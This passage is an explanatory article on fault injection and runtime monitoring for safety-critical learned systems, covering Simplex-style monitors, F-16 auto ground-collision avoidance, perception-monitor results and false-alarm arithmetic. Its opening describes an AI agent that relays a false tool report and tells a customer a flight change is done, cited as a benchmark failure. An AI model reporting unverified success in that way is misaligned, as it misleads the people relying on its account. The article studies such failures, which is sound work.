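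The results can be hard to interpret even when the injection works perfectly. Suppose an airline's booking tool falsely reports that it has changed a flight, and the agent tells the customer that the change is complete. The agent could have found the error by looking up the booking. If it looked before replying, it disregarded the evidence, but if it looked only afterwards, it acted too soon, and the two failures need different fixes.

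*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that saw evidence against false information before using it from those that saw the evidence only later. In 44 of its 1,191 runs with injected faults, the agent relied on the false information and saw evidence against it at some point. In only 17 of those runs had the agent seen the evidence before first using the information. Counting all 44 agents as having disregarded the evidence would more than double the true number.

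Developers can also train agents on injected errors. Kraishan reports that one such method, PALADIN, raised the share of successful recoveries from 24% to 90%. Those errors came from a known list, but agents in use will also encounter errors that are not on it.

### Mistakes missing from the list

The same limit applies to the car. Suppose testers inject 1,000 imaginary pedestrians at random positions on the road, and the car ignores them all because the radar finds nothing there. The car could still brake hard for a painting. Some towns paint pictures of children on the road to slow drivers down, and if there is a metal drain cover beside the picture, the detector may report a child and the radar may report an object in the same place.

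The 0.3% bound was correct for false pedestrian detections at random positions. It did not apply to false detections with a matching radar reflection, because the fault model did not include them. More injections of the original kind would lower the bound further, but the car would be just as likely to brake for the painting.

Engineers can improve the list of faults to inject by running the detector on labelled recordings and injecting the mistakes it makes, together with the radar data from the same moments. They can also use the recordings to estimate how often each mistake occurs, which they cannot do through injection. But this method finds only the mistakes that the detector makes on those recordings.

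## What runtime monitors catch and what they miss

A runtime monitor works during the drive, so it can respond to a mistake that nobody has recorded or injected. How well it responds depends mostly on what it can measure. Monitors work well when the danger can be measured as a physical quantity, such as distance to the ground, and much less well when they have to detect that a camera system has missed a pedestrian.

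Monitors differ in what they watch:

| What the monitor watches | What it checks | Example in the braking chain | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's physical state | Whether a safe recovery is still possible | Can the car still stop before the object on the radar? | An object that the radar does not report |
| The component's output | Whether the output is within limits and agrees with other sensors | Does each detected pedestrian have a plausible height and a radar reflection? | A pedestrian whom both sensors miss |
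| The component's input | Whether the input resembles the training data | Is the image about as bright and sharp as the training images? | A mistake on an ordinary-looking image |

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for watching a physical state is the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The architecture has four parts:

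1. A *complex controller* performs well, but engineers cannot fully verify it. It may be a neural network.
2. A simple *trusted controller* does little except keep the system safe, for example by braking hard.
3. The *recoverable states* are those from which engineers have proved that the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on.
4. A *switching rule* predicts where the complex controller's next command would take the system. If the result is a recoverable state, the command goes through. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over.

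A state can break no safety rule and still be unrecoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, when no controller can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls such a state admissible but not recoverable. The monitor therefore has to switch controllers while recovery is still possible, usually with a margin for how far the system can move before the next check.

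Under this rule, a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one. The proof uses the invariant-set argument from formal verification and does not depend on the complex controller, so developers can retrain that controller without redoing the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* explains that the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority rather than to verify it.

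It is hard to work out which states are recoverable, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that this limits how good the switching rule can be. If engineers count too many states as recoverable, the switch comes too late, and if they count too few, the trusted controller takes over unnecessarily. They can calculate the set of recoverable states in advance, but this soon becomes impractical for complicated systems. The monitor can instead simulate a recovery from the current state at every check, but long simulations are sensitive to small measurement errors. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives the rule one component at a time from contracts, so nobody has to analyse every state of the whole system.

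Engineers must also decide when the monitor should return control to the complex controller. If the monitor releases the brakes as soon as the danger passes, the controller may immediately recreate the danger, and the car will repeatedly brake and release. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter. A *latched* monitor avoids it by keeping control until some further condition holds, such as the car having stopped.

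### Stopping from 20 metres per second

Suppose the car in the braking chain is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary object. It can slow by 6 metres per second every second, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. With speed v, delay τ and deceleration a, the distance it needs is

vτ + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 metres.

The monitor must therefore act when the object is at least 39.3 metres away. If it checks every tenth of a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks. When the object is 41 metres away, the monitor must brake at once, because by the next check the object will be 39 metres away and it will be too late.

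The answer changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 39.3 m |
| The car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 41.5 m |
| The delay is 0.5 seconds | 43.3 m |
| A wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | 56 m |
| The car is travelling at 30 m/s | 84 m |

A monitor with a fixed threshold of 39.3 metres would work on a dry road, but on the wet road the car would still hit the object at about 42 kilometres an hour.

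### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. One example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. The system repeatedly simulates one manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up hard. It compares the predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and takes control if the path would come too close to the ground.

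In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The "complex controller" in this case was a human, but the monitor's operation did not depend on that.

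Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and only their third was to prevent collisions. Pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot predicted that they probably would after a single false activation. To find the right moment to intervene, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From this, engineers judged that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

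ASTM International's standard F3269 covers run-time assurance. The first version, from 2017, applied Simplex to unmanned aircraft. Engineers concentrate their verification on the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller, so the complex function does not have to meet the usual standard by itself. A 2021 revision also allows other designs, such as filters that adjust a dangerous command slightly instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it.

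In a 40-minute simulation of one spacecraft approaching another, the approaching craft had to stay at least half a kilometre away and slow down as it got closer. At each one-second step, the monitor searched for a safe path to an orbit where the craft could wait, and it took over if the controller's next command would leave no such path.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) sets out the precautions for a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. A run-time monitor would prevent collisions, and a human safety pilot would be ready to take over at any time. The flights would involve only two aircraft, in daylight, in scenarios that engineers had already simulated. Because of these restrictions, even a perfect result would reveal little about how the monitor performs in unexpected situations.

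### Why perception is harder to monitor

The F-16's monitor can rely on a trusted map of the terrain because hills do not move. Engineers cannot give a car a similar map of pedestrians, who do move. To judge whether the camera detector has missed a pedestrian, a monitor needs to know where the pedestrians are, which is the detector's own task. If engineers had another method that could do this reliably, they would use it in place of the detector.

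The radar in the braking chain solves part of the problem. If the camera detector misses a stationary van in the car's path, the radar still measures the van's distance, and the monitor applies the brakes in time. But when the cyclist's reflection merges with that of a parked van beside the lane, the radar reports no object in the car's path, so the monitor has nothing to apply the stopping-distance rule to. The proof behind the rule is still correct, but it covers only objects reported to the monitor.

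When no second sensor can check the detector's results, monitors rely on indirect signs of a mistake. A *confidence monitor* raises an alarm when the detector gives its own results low scores. A *novelty monitor* raises one when an image looks unlike the training images. Other monitors check the values inside the network for patterns that tend to accompany errors. These monitors can show that a mistake is more likely than usual, but none can confirm that a person is standing in the road.

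### How many mistakes the monitors find

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked that the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range. The second compared simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third looked for unusual values inside the network. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images, including cases where it put the runway in slightly the wrong place. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

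| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position and angle | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected 41% of images at random would catch 41% of the errors, so catching about half is only a modest improvement. The image-properties monitor did hardly better than chance. The monitor inside the network was the most selective, but it caught only a fifth of the errors.

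Dario and colleagues then damaged the images. With light random noise, the image-properties monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images, including nearly all those the network still handled correctly. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the monitor caught 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors leave the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

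Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried to detect when a lidar system misses a road user in the area ahead of a car. Their monitor reads values inside the detector over four successive frames, covering a second and a half. Engineers can make it more sensitive, at the cost of more false alarms:

| Frames with a missed road user that the monitor catches | Other frames that cause a false alarm |
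|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

The detector missed at least one person or object in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. At the most sensitive setting in the table, the monitor would flag about 872 of these frames and raise about 3,870 false alarms. Only about 18% of the flagged frames would contain a miss, compared with 15% of all frames. The detector's own confidence was worse than chance at predicting misses, probably because crowded scenes contain more misses but also more objects that the detector recognises easily. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as an extra signal that takes little compute but cannot assure safety by itself.

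A monitor trained directly on a detector's mistakes can do much better. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compared the values inside a person detector with those from a separate, general-purpose vision model, and trained their monitor to recognise photos in which the detector had missed somebody. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photos that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all the photos. The monitor flags photos in which the detector probably missed somebody but doesn't locate the person, so the car would still need a safe way to respond.

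Three novelty monitors raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%, because most of the photos the detector failed on were not unusual. Novelty was more informative for sketches, where two of these monitors did better than the trained one. The trained monitor's advantage also shrank in bad weather, where it raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. It needs a second large network, and Zimmermann and colleagues had not yet measured the delay this adds.

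The most favourable result comes from *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), whose monitor caught 29 of 31 perception failures that the system had not reported. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 99%. The paper's 95% upper limit on false alarms is 3.6% of scenarios. If each scenario lasted a minute, that limit would still allow about two false alarms an hour.

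### Limits on recognising unfamiliar inputs

Novelty monitors also face a mathematical limit. They learn only from familiar inputs but must later distinguish these from unfamiliar ones. If the same input can belong to either group, no monitor can always be right. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the task can be impossible even when the two groups never overlap, however many examples the monitor learns from.

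Suppose a sensor reports a single number, and its 1,000 training readings are scattered between 0 and 1. The training data can't establish whether every reading in that range is familiar or whether some readings in the gaps between the training readings are unfamiliar. A monitor that accepts readings in the gaps will miss any unfamiliar ones, while a monitor that rejects them will raise constant false alarms if the whole range is familiar. More data makes the gaps smaller but never removes them.

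The task becomes possible with further assumptions. If every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than some known distance, the monitor can accept anything within that distance of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as it collects examples. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the familiar inputs also occupy a limited region, a fixed number of examples is enough for any chosen accuracy. But that number can be enormous. Ten measurements with ten distinguishable levels each have 10 billion combinations, and an image has far more than ten measurements.

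Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also proved several impossibility theorems, but found that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. The theorems therefore do not rule out a novelty monitor that works on the road, but they do mean that its success depends on how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, which cannot be determined from the training data. Even a perfect novelty monitor would accept familiar kinds of images on which the detector often fails, such as a person in dark clothes at night.

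### 360 false alarms an hour

A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1%, which may look acceptable in a table of results, means 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. At the 5% setting that Zimmermann and colleagues used, there would be 1,800 an hour. Limiting false alarms to one in 100 hours would require a rate of one in 3.6 million frames.

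Engineers can require an alarm on three frames in a row before the car reacts. This would reduce false alarms from 360 an hour to about one every 28 hours if they were independent, but successive frames are nearly identical, so whatever causes one false alarm will often cause another. If the false alarms come in runs of ten frames, the car will still react to 36 of these runs an hour. Waiting for the third frame also delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, which increases the stopping distance in the earlier example from 39.3 to 43.3 metres.

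How many false alarms people can tolerate depends on what the system does after an alarm. Hobbs and colleagues contrast fighter aircraft with lifts, whose doors can reopen unnecessarily without much harm because passengers can take the stairs. A car could slow slightly after a weak alarm and brake hard only when the radar confirms the alarm. This makes false alarms less dangerous, but slowing slightly may not be enough when the alarm is real.

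### When the detector and the monitor miss the same person

An accident of this kind requires the detector to make an error and the monitor to miss it:

P(hazard) = P(detector error) × P(monitor misses it, given a detector error).

People often estimate how many objects a detector and its monitor will both miss by multiplying their average miss rates, and the result can be far too low. Suppose that out of 100,000 pedestrians, the camera detector misses 100 and a radar monitor misses 2,000, or 2%. If the misses were independent, both would miss about two people. But perhaps 50 of the 100 people the camera misses are half hidden behind parked vans, where the radar misses them too. Both then miss at least 50 people, or at least 25 times the estimate, although the monitor's average miss rate is still 2%.

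Separately written programs fail together on hard inputs for the same reason. The problem gets worse when the monitor shares the detector's camera or training data. Dirt on a shared lens affects both, and if the training images contain nobody pushing a bicycle, both may overlook such a person. Using a different kind of sensor for the monitor solves the problem of the dirty lens but not that of the parked van.

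The important figure is therefore the share of the detector's real errors that the monitor catches, which Yatbaz and colleagues measured. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of these errors, engineers need to test it on about 300 of them, and it must catch them all. If the detector makes one error in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, collecting 300 errors takes about 3 million encounters. That many encounters without a hazard would also show directly that the hazard rate is below one in a million, so estimating the detector's error rate and the monitor's miss rate separately saves no testing by itself.

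The split is still useful because engineers can collect detector errors without putting anyone at risk. They can look for errors in labelled recordings, or run the detector in what Herd and colleagues call shadow mode, where it processes live images but doesn't influence the car.

### The monitor as one more component

A monitor is also a component, with its own faults and interfaces. Adding one to the five-component braking chain raises the number of possible pairs of components from 10 to 15. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that run-time assurance adds cost, complexity, testing, parts that can fail and openings for attackers. They advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

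A protective system can itself become a danger. If the F-16's navigation unit failed and reported the wrong attitude, the monitor could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The monitor therefore checks the parts it depends on and does not act if one of them has failed. It also may not act during landing or aerial refuelling. Each of these exceptions depends on information from another part of the aircraft, and so creates another interface.

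Monitors can also conflict with one another. An aircraft might have one that avoids the ground, one that avoids other aircraft and one that keeps it out of forbidden airspace. Each may work correctly alone, but a climb away from the ground could lead into another aircraft's path. Engineers can build a single system that handles all the dangers together, but this greatly increases cost and development time. They can instead keep the monitors separate and have the aircraft respond to the most urgent danger first, accepting that it may sometimes cross another boundary.

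Supporters of Simplex reply that the extra parts are few, simple and worth verifying thoroughly, because the proof stays valid through every update of the complex controller. The chain of checks can also end at a component that engineers can prove correct. This reply is convincing for the stopping-distance rule, which takes a few lines of code, but it does not work for a monitor that is itself a neural network, because that monitor needs the same kind of assurance as the detector it checks.

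Even a simple monitor has to prevent more harm than it causes. If a planner would injure someone once in 100,000 hours, a monitor that prevents 90% of these injuries prevents nine per million hours. If the monitor also brakes hard for no reason once in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these stops injures somebody, it causes one injury per million hours and is clearly worthwhile. If it brakes for no reason once an hour, it causes 1,000 injuries per million hours.

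### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway may be in more danger than one that keeps going, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. During the San Francisco power cut, driverless taxis that waited at dark junctions added to the congestion.

Braking can also cause a collision from behind. Suppose a lorry is following 15 metres behind the car from the earlier example, also at 20 metres per second. Its driver takes a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 60 metres to stop. The car needs only 33.3 metres once its brakes respond, and the lorry hits it. The earlier figure of 39.3 metres was correct for the road ahead but did not account for traffic behind. To avoid both collisions, the monitor would have to act at about 51 metres and slow the car by no more than about 4.4 metres per second every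 second.

The usual reply is that a fallback need not be a stop. Hobbs and colleagues describe aeroplanes that circle in a safe area and spacecraft that wait in a safe orbit. A related system for avoiding collisions between aircraft evaluates nine manoeuvres. Engineers can apply the same idea to the car by adding a rear-facing sensor or by letting the fallback drive slowly to the side of the road.

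These fallbacks need more information than hard braking does. Before pulling over, a car has to check that nobody is standing or cycling at the side of the road. If the monitor took over because the camera detector had failed, the car may have no reliable way to check.
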